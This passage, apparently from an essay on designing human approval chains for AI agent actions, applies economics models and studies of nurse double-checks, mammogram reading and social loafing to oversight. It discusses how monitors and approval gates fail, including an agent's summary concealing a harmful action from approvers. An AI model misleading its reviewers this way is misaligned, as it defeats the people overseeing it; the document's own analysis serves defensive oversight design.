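False rejections add up across approvers in the same way as catches. If each approver wrongly rejects a share *f* of harmless actions, and the rejections are independent, *n* approvers reject 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ of them. At 3% each, two approvers block 5.9% of harmless actions and three block 8.7%. The 3% is Claude Code users' overall rejection rate, a rough stand-in for *f*. Approvers who tend to reject the same odd-looking commands would block fewer in total, between 3% and 5.9% for two approvers.

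In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out this trade-off for organisations in general. In their simplest model, an organisation accepts or rejects projects. A share α of the projects are good and bring in *x*₁ each, while the rest are bad and lose *x*₂ each. A reviewer approves a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with the lower probability *p*₂, and tells colleagues only yes or no.

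Sah and Stiglitz compare two ways of combining two reviewers, each of whom approves a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with probability *p*₂. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both approve, so good projects pass with probability *p*₁² and bad ones with probability *p*₂². In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if either approves, so the probabilities are *p*₁(2 − *p*₁) and *p*₂(2 − *p*₂). A hierarchy always accepts fewer bad projects and rejects more good ones than a polyarchy. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985), which appeared as a journal article in 1986, they extended this result to projects of any value.

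Stacked approvals are a hierarchy. Leaving aside the cost of reviewing, a hierarchy beats a polyarchy when

(1 − α)*x*₂*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) > α*x*₁*p*₁(1 − *p*₁).

The two sides of the inequality compare the gains and losses from split decisions, where one reviewer approves and the other rejects. The organisation should require both approvals if these projects lose money on average, but one approval should be enough if they make money on average. The same inequality shows whether requiring two approvals is better than using a single reviewer, because the second reviewer matters only when they disagree with the first.

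Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 5 of them dangerous, and each approver stops 13.6% of dangerous actions and 3% of harmless ones. A second independent approver stops about 0.6 more dangerous actions and blocks 29 more harmless ones, or roughly 49 harmless actions for each dangerous one. The second approval is worthwhile only if a dangerous action does more than 49 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. That could easily be true of deleting a live database, but not of editing a scratch file.

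Some approval systems contain a polyarchy that isn't labeled as one. According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to asking the user when auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If a person could overrule every block, a dangerous command would run whenever either the person or the classifier allowed it. Only the 137 commands that both stopped in the tester study would stay blocked, and the catch rate would fall from 89.0% to 13.0%. People who knew that a classifier had just blocked a command would presumably look harder at it than the testers did. But a designer who adds an appeal to reduce false rejections should also count the dangerous commands that the appeal lets through.

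Another common rule requires two approvals out of three, which Sah and Stiglitz treat as a committee. For good reviewers, it lowers both error rates. Three independent approvers who each catch 90% of harmful actions and wrongly reject 3% of harmless ones would, by majority, catch 97.2% and wrongly reject only 0.3%. For approvers who catch 13.6%, the same rule lowers the catch rate to 5.0%, because stopping a harmful action now takes two rejections and most reviewers approve. Requiring all three approvals brings the catch rate back to 35.5% but causes more false rejections. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) finds the same tradeoff in committees of fixed size, where requiring wider agreement reduces the number of bad projects accepted only by turning down more good ones.

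Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation could, in principle, screen almost perfectly by combining enough fallible reviewers in the right pattern, as long as each does better than chance. Cost prevents this, because each further level improves screening less than the one before while the expense keeps rising. Their simple model leaves out incentives and holds every reviewer's accuracy fixed, so it doesn't account for loafing or fatigue.

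### When another approver is worth the cost

A designer can put these pieces together by looking only at the requests that would reach the new approver. Let *h* be the share of those requests that are harmful, and *s* the share of the harmful ones that the new approver would catch. A harmful action that runs causes a loss *L*. The approver wrongly rejects a share *f* of the harmless requests, at a cost *B* each, and every review costs *c* in working time and delay. Another approver is worth adding if

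*hsL* > (1 − *h*)*fB* + *c*.

The left side is the expected loss averted per request, and the right side is the expected cost. The catch rate *s* has to be the rate on actions that earlier approvers missed, which is (1 − *a*)*d* rather than *d*. It should also reflect the approver's effort and queue once the chain is running.

In the same example of 1,000 requests, 5 are dangerous and the first approver catches 13.6% of those, so about 0.45% of the requests that reach the second approver are dangerous. If a review costs $2 including the delay, blocking a harmless action costs $20 in rework, and the false rejection rate is 3%, the second review costs about $2.60 per request. A second approver who independently catches 13.6% of dangerous requests then pays off if a dangerous action would cost more than about $4,300 on average. With high dependence between the approvers, that threshold doubles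 to about $8,600.

The result is very sensitive to how rare harm is. If only 5 requests in 100,000 are dangerous, the threshold for the independent approver rises from $4,300 to about $430,000. Under a blanket rule that every action needs two approvals, reviewers spend most of their time on the many requests where *h* and *L* are tiny, rather than on the few where both are high.

The calculation changes if the operator is dishonest, because the operator's approval then stops none of the harmful requests. If the second approver catches 13.6% of harmful requests, the chain catches at most 13.6%, however many other requests the operator approves honestly. It may catch less, because an insider can choose a command that looks routine and write a reassuring summary. Without the second approver, though, the chain would catch nothing, so an approver who adds too little against honest mistakes can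 still be worth adding against insiders.

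## Keeping the second review independent of the first

Reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same harmful actions, even if they never speak to each other. If the second reviewer also knows that the first approved an action, they may notice something wrong and approve it anyway, because the earlier approval suggests that their own concern is mistaken. Deferring in this way can be sensible, so even diligent and confident reviewers may do it.

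### When it makes sense to follow earlier approvals

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates the problem with a hundred people choosing in turn between two restaurants, A and B. All of them think A is very slightly more likely to be the better one, and each also has a private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer the first one's tip, which cancels their own, so they follow the slight general preference and choose A. The third person learns nothing from the second one's choice and reasons the same way, as does everyone after them. All hundred eat at A, despite the ninety-nine tips for B.

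*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a similar model, published the same year. In an informational cascade, each person does best to copy the people before them, regardless of their own information.

A chain of approvals can get there by the third signature. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and approving a harmful one is as bad as rejecting a harmless one. Each approver's private judgement is right 70% of the time, for harmful and harmless requests alike. The first two approvers acted on their own judgement, and the third sees both approvals. The odds that the request is harmless, starting from 1 : 1, are then

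- 7 : 3 after the first approval
- 49 : 9 after the second
- 49 × 3 : 9 × 7, or 7 : 3 again, once the third approver counts their own doubt.

The third approver thinks the request looks harmful but is 70% sure that it is harmless, so they approve it. They would also have approved it if it had looked fine, so the chain catches only the 91% of harmful requests that two approvers catch. Three people acting on their own judgement would have caught 97.3%.

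Harm is much rarer than that in practice, so a doubt should count for less. If 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a lone approver with a doubt should still put the odds at about 85 to 1 that the request is harmless. Rejecting it makes sense if allowing a harmful action would be more than 85 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. After two approvals by people who actually checked the request, the same doubt leaves the odds at 464 to 1, so the third approver should reject it only if allowing a harmful action would be more than 464 times as bad, a threshold over five times higher.

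The calculation treats every doubt as equally weak, but a cascade mostly suppresses hunches. In the invented database case, someone who knew that the quarterly invoicing program read the table would have had near-proof, and two earlier approvals shouldn't have changed their mind. In the half-and-half example, a more skilled approver, one whose judgement is right more than 84.5% of the time, should also act on a doubt even after two approvals. Bikhchandani and colleagues also used cascades to explain why a little new public information can suddenly reverse what everyone is doing.

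The third approver also has to believe that the others checked, and may be wrong about that. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If they approved harmless ones at the 97% rate seen among Claude Code's users, one of their approvals should shift the odds by a factor of only 1.12, compared with 2.33 in the example. A third approver who knew this would still doubt the action and reject it. But the log records "approved" whether or not the reviewer checked carefully, so people can easily mistake a quick click for a careful check.

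If earlier approvals have already determined an approver's decision, reading the request wastes their time. A reasonable person would stop reading, and an auditor could not distinguish this from rubber-stamping. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) cites research on what people do when information takes effort or money to acquire.

### When every approver has a veto

Hiding the earlier verdicts stops a cascade, but approvers can still discount their own doubts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed why in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a model of juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict, so a juror who wants the right verdict should assume that they have. That implies the others' evidence mostly pointed to guilt, which gives the juror a reason to discount a private doubt. Feddersen and Pesendorfer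 found that a unanimity rule can produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

For approvals, running the action takes the place of conviction. Take the same approvers as before, with half of the requests harmful and both errors equally bad, but let nobody see anyone else's verdict. Let σ be the probability that an approver with a doubt approves anyway. Each approver then approves a harmless request with probability 0.7 + 0.3σ and a harmful one with probability 0.3 + 0.7σ. With *n* approvers who all behave alike, σ settles at the point where a doubter has nothing to gain from changing course:

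((0.7 + 0.3σ) / (0.3 + 0.7σ))ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7 / 0.3.

| Approvers | Doubters who approve anyway | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 9% |
| 3 | 31% | 14% |
| 12 | 82% | 21% |

Adding a third approver increases the number of harmful requests that get approved, even though all three want the right outcome and none can see the others' decisions.

This happens in a real chain only if the approvers want the same thing, believe that the others are examining the request, and take account of when their own vote matters. Few people would do the last of these formally, but "if there were a problem, someone else would stop it" is much the same thought. The result also depends on the stakes. With three approvers and half of requests harmful, an approver who has doubts but assumes that the other two found nothing wrong still sees a 30% chance of harm, and should reject the request if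 harm is more than 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful block.

Most importantly, the jurors in this model can only vote. An approver can usually ask a question, which lets the others hear the doubt before anyone decides. A designer can make this easier by adding a third button, "hold and discuss", that pauses the action without rejecting it.

### Double-checking medicines

In many hospitals, nurses must have a colleague check a medicine before they give it. Unlike the models, this practice shows what people do when a rule requires two signatures. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) argues for ending mandatory double-checks, based mainly on two studies by Westbrook's own team.

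In the earlier study, from 2021, observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required a second check for most medicines, prohibited the two nurses from sharing details beforehand, and included a flow chart. Of the 3,563 doses that needed a double-check, 36 (1.0%) got an independent check and 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed one, in which one nurse told the other something about what they should find. The other 231 got an incomplete check or none.

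A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked compared what the nurses gave with the patients' records. The reviewer counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing, as an error. The odds ratios below compare double-checked doses with the rest, adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances. A ratio below 1 means the double-checked doses had lower odds of an error.

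| | Double-check mandatory | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses double-checked | 3,332 | 416 |
| Of those, independently | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, other doses | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The mandatory checks showed no clear benefit, but the interval is wide because so few of these doses went without a check, and it doesn't rule out a useful reduction in errors. Only 36 checks were independent, which is too few to show whether independence helps.

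Priming can't be the whole explanation, since nearly all the optional checks were primed too. A nurse who asks for an optional check probably has a particular worry, which gives the colleague something specific to look at. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often. Most of the difference in errors came from wrong doses, where a second calculation could plausibly help. But the nurses who asked may have been more careful in ways the adjustment didn't account for.

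*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, notes that a documented check isn't necessarily an independent one. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague all hinder double-checking. An operator and a team lead who share a chat channel could just as easily discuss an AI agent's action together instead of reviewing it separately.

### What independent checks caught in a trial

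In the team's later study, from 2026, nurses had to do their double-checks independently. Working in pairs, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double-checks, in random order. The researchers had planted errors in the sets, which gave the nurses 640 chances to catch one. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors, and independent double-checks caught 77.7%.

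That is a gap of 11.4 percentage points. After the researchers' adjustment, double-checks caught 11% more errors than single checks did (ratio 1.11, 95% interval 1.01 to 1.21). This 11% is a relative increase, so applying it to the single-check rate of 66.3% gives about 74%, a gain of only about 7 percentage points.

If two nurses each caught 66.3% and their misses were independent, together they would have caught 88.6%. The second nurse added about half of that possible gain on the raw figures, and about a third on the adjusted ratio. In Yang and Park's formula, the degree of dependence *a* was about 49% on the raw figures, almost exactly Swain and Guttmann's "high" level, and about 67% on the adjusted ratio.

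| Nurses | Single check | Independent double-check | Two such nurses, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Only the experienced nurses gained from double-checking. Their adjusted ratio was 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44), compared with 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) for the early-career nurses. But the early-career nurses caught more than the experienced ones when working alone, so the result doesn't show that junior staff make poor reviewers.

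Social loafing probably explains part of this. Westbrook reports that each nurse was 10% less likely to catch a planted error when working in a pair than when checking alone. The 77.7% is what the two nurses caught between them. Early-career nurses' detection was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they went first in a double-check. They eased off even though neither nurse told the other what to find, so hiding verdicts is not enough to keep up people's effort.

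Loafing can explain only part of the shortfall. If each nurse's catch rate fell by 10%, from 66.3% to 59.7%, two nurses whose misses were independent would still catch about 84% of errors. The rest of the shortfall could come from errors that most nurses find hard to spot, or from chance.

Each double-checked set took about five minutes longer. Nurses in the study overwhelmingly said that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward. An approval gate has an advantage because software can keep two approvers apart without either having to stop work and find the other.

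An earlier simulation, Douglass, Elder and Watson's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), also favoured double-checking. Seven of 21 pairs of nurses identified the planted errors, against 2 of 22 in the single-check group. The pairs still missed many errors, and in some pairs a more experienced colleague talked a nurse out of a correct suspicion, so a second person can also lower the catch rate.

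### The dispute over mandatory checks

Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and found insufficient evidence that double-checks reduce errors or harm. They rated only three as good. Of these, one found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 looked at changes in harm to patients.

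The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, objected to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, pointing out that all seven studies that tested the effect of double-checks had found fewer errors with them. ISMP appears to count any reduction in errors, while the review counts only those that were statistically significant. Seven results in the same direction are some evidence that double-checks reduce errors. But several of the studies were small, and some relied on staff to report their own errors, so the same bias could affect many of them.

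ISMP recommends independent double-checks only for a few especially dangerous drugs and tasks, and not even for every drug on its high-alert list. It says barriers and computer systems that block an error outright should come first. It also wants the second nurse to ask whether the drug suits the patient, as well as confirm that the label matches the order, and nobody asked that kind of question in the database case.

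Westbrook and ISMP therefore agree that blanket checking wastes nurses' time, but disagree about what should replace it. ISMP would keep a short list of compulsory checks, while Westbrook would let nurses judge when they need one, and cites an intensive care unit that dropped mandatory checks. Neither position follows directly from the trials. The 2021 study is strong evidence that a written rule doesn't produce independent checks, but much weaker evidence that independent checks wouldn't work. The 2026 trial suggests that independent checks can work for some people, though with a trade-off.

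England's health service is preparing to test a single check as the default. *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a feasibility study planned for six hospital services. Newly qualified and agency nurses could use a "supported single check", doing the whole check alone but asking a colleague about one specific point, such as a difficult calculation. Fylan and colleagues note that hospitals also use double-checks to stop staff from diverting controlled drugs, which the studies of errors don't address.

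### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast cancer screening provides more data and a clearer test of hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer. In many European programmes, two specialists read each woman's mammograms, and either can propose recalling her for further tests. A recall corresponds to rejecting an agent's action, and an all-clear to approving it.

A second reader who is blinded to the first reader's verdict finds more cancers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in 99,013 Dutch screens, the first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82. The recall rate rose from 3.0% to 3.6%, or roughly seven extra recalls for each extra cancer.

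When the two readers disagree in English breast screening programmes, a third reader or a group decides whether to recall the woman. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* analysed data on 805,206 women. According to the summary by Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, it found that this arrangement detected more cancers than a single reader would have, with fewer recalls. The cancers that only the second reader found tended to be smaller and of lower grade, so they may have mattered less than the average cancer.

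Cooper and colleagues used records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres to compare second readers who could see the first reader's verdict with those who couldn't. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her in 74.7% of cases with the verdict visible and 69.8% with it hidden. When the first reader had given the all-clear, the second proposed a recall in 2.32% of cases with the verdict visible and 2.33% with it hidden. Second readers who could see the verdict appear to have copied some recalls but no all-clears.

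That is mildly reassuring for stacked approvals, where the second person sees only requests that the first has cleared. Cooper and colleagues also cite less reassuring Dutch evidence, a 2015 study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues of 87,487 screens. The programme switched between blinded and unblinded reading each month and recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so a second reader could change the outcome only by recalling someone the first had cleared. Blinding raised the share of cancers caught from 76% to 83%, which suggests that unblinded second readers had been deferring to the first reader's all-clears.

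| Programme | When readers disagree | Cancers caught, second reader blinded | Cancers caught, second reader unblinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | automatic recall | 83% | 76% |
| England | third reader or group decides | 82.4% | 82.6% |

The Dutch comparison is fairer because the same programme used both methods in turn, while most English centres used only one. First readers at the blinded English centres also recalled fewer women, although no earlier verdict could have influenced them, so those centres probably differed in other ways. In the Netherlands, blinding led to 0.9 more cancers found per 1,000 women, but also to 4.4 more recalls.

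The rule for disagreements may also explain some of the difference. A Dutch reader who overruled an all-clear sent the woman straight for tests, while an English reader only sent her mammograms to a colleague for another opinion. People may disagree more freely when doing so starts a discussion. Neither study tested this, but it fits the jury model, where the problem arises because jurors can express doubt only through their votes.

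### Seniority and reading order

Deference also depends on who reviewed first. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms read by 11 people in north-east Scotland. Second readers could not initially see the first reader's opinion or identity, but could choose to look them up. They agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less with those who had less. The correlation between the experience gap and agreement was moderate, at −0.395.

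The records don't show who looked up the first opinion, so de Vries and colleagues inferred deference from the pattern of agreement. They found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers it detected, but the estimates for many pairs were too noisy to rule one out.

If an approval chain must run in sequence with names visible, this is a reason to let the junior person go first. The senior colleague can still dismiss the junior's correct suspicion, as happened in the trial by Douglass and colleagues. Two blind reviews avoid both problems.

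Another idea is to stop reviewers from getting tired on the same cases. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports the CO-OPS trial, which included 1,194,147 women at 46 English centres. Software randomly assigned each batch of mammograms to be read by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. If attention fades through a batch, opposite orders should mean that one reader is fresh for the cases the other reads when tired.

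Having the two readers review cases in opposite orders made no difference. They found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same, and they disagreed about equally often. The result was the same in the 16 centres where the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decisions, so copying didn't hide a benefit.

The likely reason is that these readers' attention never faded enough to matter. Over 40 cases, the first reader's recall rate fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, but their cancer detection rate stayed level. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early in it, so shuffling the order might do more for approvers like them. Shuffling takes almost no effort to try, although the trial gives no reason to expect much from it when reviewers are specialists working through short batches.

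### Design choices that protect independence

The Sydney hospital's experience suggests that designers should build independence into the software rather than rely on a policy document. Screening software in England does this by showing the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. Second readers can still find that opinion in the paper notes, but Cooper and colleagues think they rarely have time to look.

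An approval system can run the two reviews in parallel and reveal the answers only when it has both. If the first approver rejects 3% of requests, the second reviews only about 3% more requests than if the reviews ran in sequence, and neither waits for the other. Until both have answered, the system should also hide names and comments and keep notifications about the request out of shared channels.

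Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second doesn't prevent errors that come from what both people read. Suppose each of two approvers catches 60% of harmful actions, but in 30% of harmful cases the agent's summary conceals the problem from anyone who relies on it. Each approver must then catch 86% of the other cases to reach 60% overall. Together they catch 98% of those cases, which is 69% of all harmful actions, compared with the 84% expected if their misses were independent. Adding more approvers who rely on the same summary can't raise the total above 70%.

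The remedy is to show the approvers what the action will do, using information that doesn't come from the agent. For the database deletion, the database could supply the number of rows, the state of the backups and a year's record of which programs read the table. One approver could also start with the agent's plan while the other sees only the effects. Someone still has to choose which effects to show, and a bad choice would mislead both approvers even if they worked independently.

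The agent's proposal can also sway reviewers, as a colleague's verdict can. De Vries and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which an AI's wrong suggestions influenced mammogram readers at every level of experience, and influenced the least experienced most. So two approvers may both be following the agent even if they never see each other's answers.

The system can ask each approver to record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. "Which programs will stop working if this table disappears?" is a better question than "Does this look safe?", because a person can't answer it by clicking yes. The system should keep the first answer even if the approver later changes it, so that any initial doubt stays on record. The low switching rates in *What is Human in Judgment?* fit this approach, but they are only indirect evidence because the experiment didn't include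 a group that saw the AI's advice first. Writing an answer takes time, so it suits a few serious actions better than many routine ones.

Approvers with different knowledge are less likely to miss the same things, as the example of the finance reviewer showed, and a specialist who has doubts is more likely to stick to them when other people have approved. Each approver should get a different written question. The operator would confirm that the command does only what the task needs, and someone from finance would say whether any report or invoice depends on the table.

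The supported single check that Fylan and colleagues plan to try suggests an arrangement that takes less work. The operator would review the whole request and ask the finance department only "Do you use this table?", without mentioning that the deletion looks fine. The person in finance wouldn't need to understand the command and would have no earlier verdict to defer to.

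## Keeping each approver answerable when several sign

Hiding one approver's verdict from another doesn't make either of them check carefully, as the loafing among the nurses in Westbrook's study showed. Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin have studied the same problem in people who check automated systems, and their experiments suggest a way to reduce it.

### Two people checking the same automation

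Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which participants did several tasks at once, including monitoring an automated process and cross-checking its work. Some participants did the monitoring alone and others shared it with a partner. Some of those with partners understood that only the team's performance would count, while the others expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment.

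People who expected only a team evaluation made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. Together, a pair of them found no more failures than one person working alone. People who expected individual feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as those working alone, so a pair of them together found more than one person did. The feedback would come only at the end, so they checked more than the team-evaluated group because they expected it, not because they had learned from it.

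By the earlier break-even calculation, when each person's catch rate falls by a quarter, an independent pair loses its advantage only if one person working alone would catch about 89% or more. So either the people working alone in these experiments were very good, or partners tended to overlook the same failures. With reviewers as weak as Anthropic's testers, a pair with the same loss would catch 19.4% if their misses were independent. If their misses were highly dependent, the pair would catch 14.8%, hardly better than one tester's 13.6%.

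An earlier experiment had found the same pattern. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, gave 46 people a simulated chemical plant to run. Those who shared the monitoring cross-checked significantly less than those working alone and were more prone to miss unexpected failures. This effect was smaller when people expected individual feedback. So the remedy has worked more than once, but only in the laboratory, with people who were not responsible for a real plant.

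The task in these experiments is closer to approving an agent's actions than it may sound. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes a version in which an automated controller repeatedly presented a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. Participants could open the raw readings to check the diagnosis, and a full check meant opening two of them. An item disappeared if nobody started a check within five seconds. Participants also had to order chemicals and exchange coolant at the same time.

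Some of the 36 participants worked alone, and others met a partner who would monitor the same controller from the next desk. The partners could not see each other's screens or talk, and they knew that a failure found by either would count for both.

| | Items fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 85 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125 | 87% |
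| Two people each checking as much as a person alone, independently (calculated) | 137 | 95% |

Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, because the pairs' advantage over people working alone was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18). That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small experiment. On average, the pairs achieved about half the gain expected from two people checking with full effort, and 36 people are too few to rule out a real improvement of that size. The automation also never failed, so the table counts checks, not failures caught.

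Over the 48-minute session, people working alone checked slightly more as they went on, while people with partners checked slightly less. The pairs' lead came mostly from the first eight minutes. This trend is more worrying for an approval chain that has to run for years, because a newly added second approval could look useful in its first week and lose much of its value later.

People with partners knew they shared the responsibility, but they reported feeling about as motivated and as liable as people working alone, so asking them would not have revealed any of this.

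### Checking one after the other

In most approval chains, the second person starts after the first has finished. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this arrangement by having people search images for rare targets, a task modelled on reading mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs.

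When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither loafed. The teams spent more time, covered more of each image and found more targets than people working alone, though they also raised more false alarms. When the marks were visible, the second inspectors searched for significantly less time than the first and raised fewer false alarms, but the teams still found more targets than people working alone.

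This is more encouraging for stacked approvals than the experiments on simultaneous monitoring. It also fits two earlier experiments on chemical quality control that Cymek reviews. People who checked second and could see a highly reliable colleague's ratings checked substantially less themselves, and so caught fewer defects. People who checked first did not ease off, and nobody did when the ratings were hidden. In both experiments, two people together caught more defects than one. However, the early-career nurses in Westbrook's trial did ease off when they went first.

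The second person seems to relax more when the first appears more reliable. In a study of document checking that Cymek cites, second readers spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a very reliable reader, but not when they followed a less reliable one. In another study, some inspectors checking copper parts for flaws were told that they were following a highly experienced colleague. They did as well as inspectors who weren't told this, probably because they could see that the colleague had found only 66% of the flaws.

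An approval queue can make a careless first approver look careful to the second. If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, an operator who approves everything without reading will still be right 99.5% of the time. The team lead, who approves second, sees a long run of approvals that caused no trouble and concludes that the operator is careful. These experiments suggest that this belief leads a second checker to relax. To correct it, the lead needs a record of what the operator catches, which the approvals don't provide.

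### When people stop loafing

Karau and Williams's meta-analysis of 78 studies, *Social Loafing* (1993), is still the usual starting point on the subject. It found a moderate loss of effort across many kinds of task. Their explanation is that people work hard on a shared task when they think their work is likely to affect a result they care about. Loafing is therefore stronger when nobody can evaluate the individual, when the task seems unimportant, when a colleague is likely to do well anyway, and when one person's contribution duplicates another's.

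A routine second approval meets all four conditions. Nobody sees how carefully the lead read the request, most requests are trivial, the operator is competent, and both people are checking the same thing. People also make less effort in groups when the task is mental. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. They also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

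Sharing a task can also make people work harder. People sometimes put in extra effort to make up for a weak partner, which psychologists call social compensation. They may also try harder when each person's contribution is visible and they want to outdo the others. An organisation can encourage this effort by telling the second approver how much the first tends to miss. "The operator catches about half of the bad commands we plant" is a better reason to read carefully than "the operator has already checked this". The organisation shouldn't weaken its first approver to make the second more careful.

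### Sharing the duty with a machine

Approvers share responsibility with the agent as well as with other people. Skitka tested the effect of adding a second person when someone already has an automated aid. In a simple flight simulation, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events that needed a response, and six times it gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

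Across the experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second crew member did not significantly change either number. If the members of each pair had worked as independent observers, an overall average of 1.85 would have meant roughly 2.6 misses for people working alone and 1.1 for pairs. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have shown a gap that wide.

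Loafing is only one possible reason. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to speak up. Nobody measured how closely either person watched. Cymek and colleagues report that a later experiment by Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell, *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), also found no obvious benefit from a team.

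The experiment on pairs also tested several kinds of warning. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction had no reliable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining the specific mistakes that people make with automated aids reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't help participants catch events that the aid failed to announce. A line in an approval policy saying that approvers "must check" is much like the "Verify" warning, which had no reliable effect.

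In a separate experiment by Skitka with 80 students, those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Among participants with the aid, agreeing that it had let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks correlated with missing events (0.44) and following wrong instructions (0.66). But they answered that question afterwards, so some may have been explaining mistakes they knew they had made.

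A person can also keep checking while paying less attention. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. One group worked alone. The other received boards on which an industrial robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 pictures but missed five in the last 80. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

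Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of every board, took their time and rated their own effort as high, but the people following the robot apparently looked in the right places with less attention. Careless approvers may be hard to spot from a log for the same reason. Time on the page and details opened can identify someone who clicks at once, but they may look normal for someone who spent longer without thinking.

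### Whether making people accountable works

Individual feedback helped in the chemical plant, so a designer might expect any kind of personal accountability to help. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) supports that view. Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation errors than those without such accountability.

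Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern airliners fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes misled them. Imposing accountability on some pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, whatever the experimenters had told them. But the researchers made that comparison after the fact, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more.

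The pilots may have felt answerable long before the experiment, leaving little for an extra instruction to add. Students with no stake in the task had more room to improve. Either result suggests that recording approvers' names is not enough. If nobody reads the log, approvers are only formally accountable, and after a few months they will know that nobody reads it. Participants in the Berlin experiments, by contrast, expected to receive feedback on work they controlled.

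What approvers have to answer for also matters. If a manager sees only how fast each approver responds, approvers have a reason to rush. They need feedback on both the harmful actions they missed and the harmless ones they blocked, because anyone can get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything.

### Bystanders and requests that nobody owns

The bystander experiments are the most famous evidence that people are less likely to act when they share a duty, but later research found limits to the effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effects from more than 7,700 participants. As Darley and Latané had found, people were less likely to help when others were present. But the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the perpetrator was still there. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise such emergencies faster and can count on other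 bystanders for physical support.

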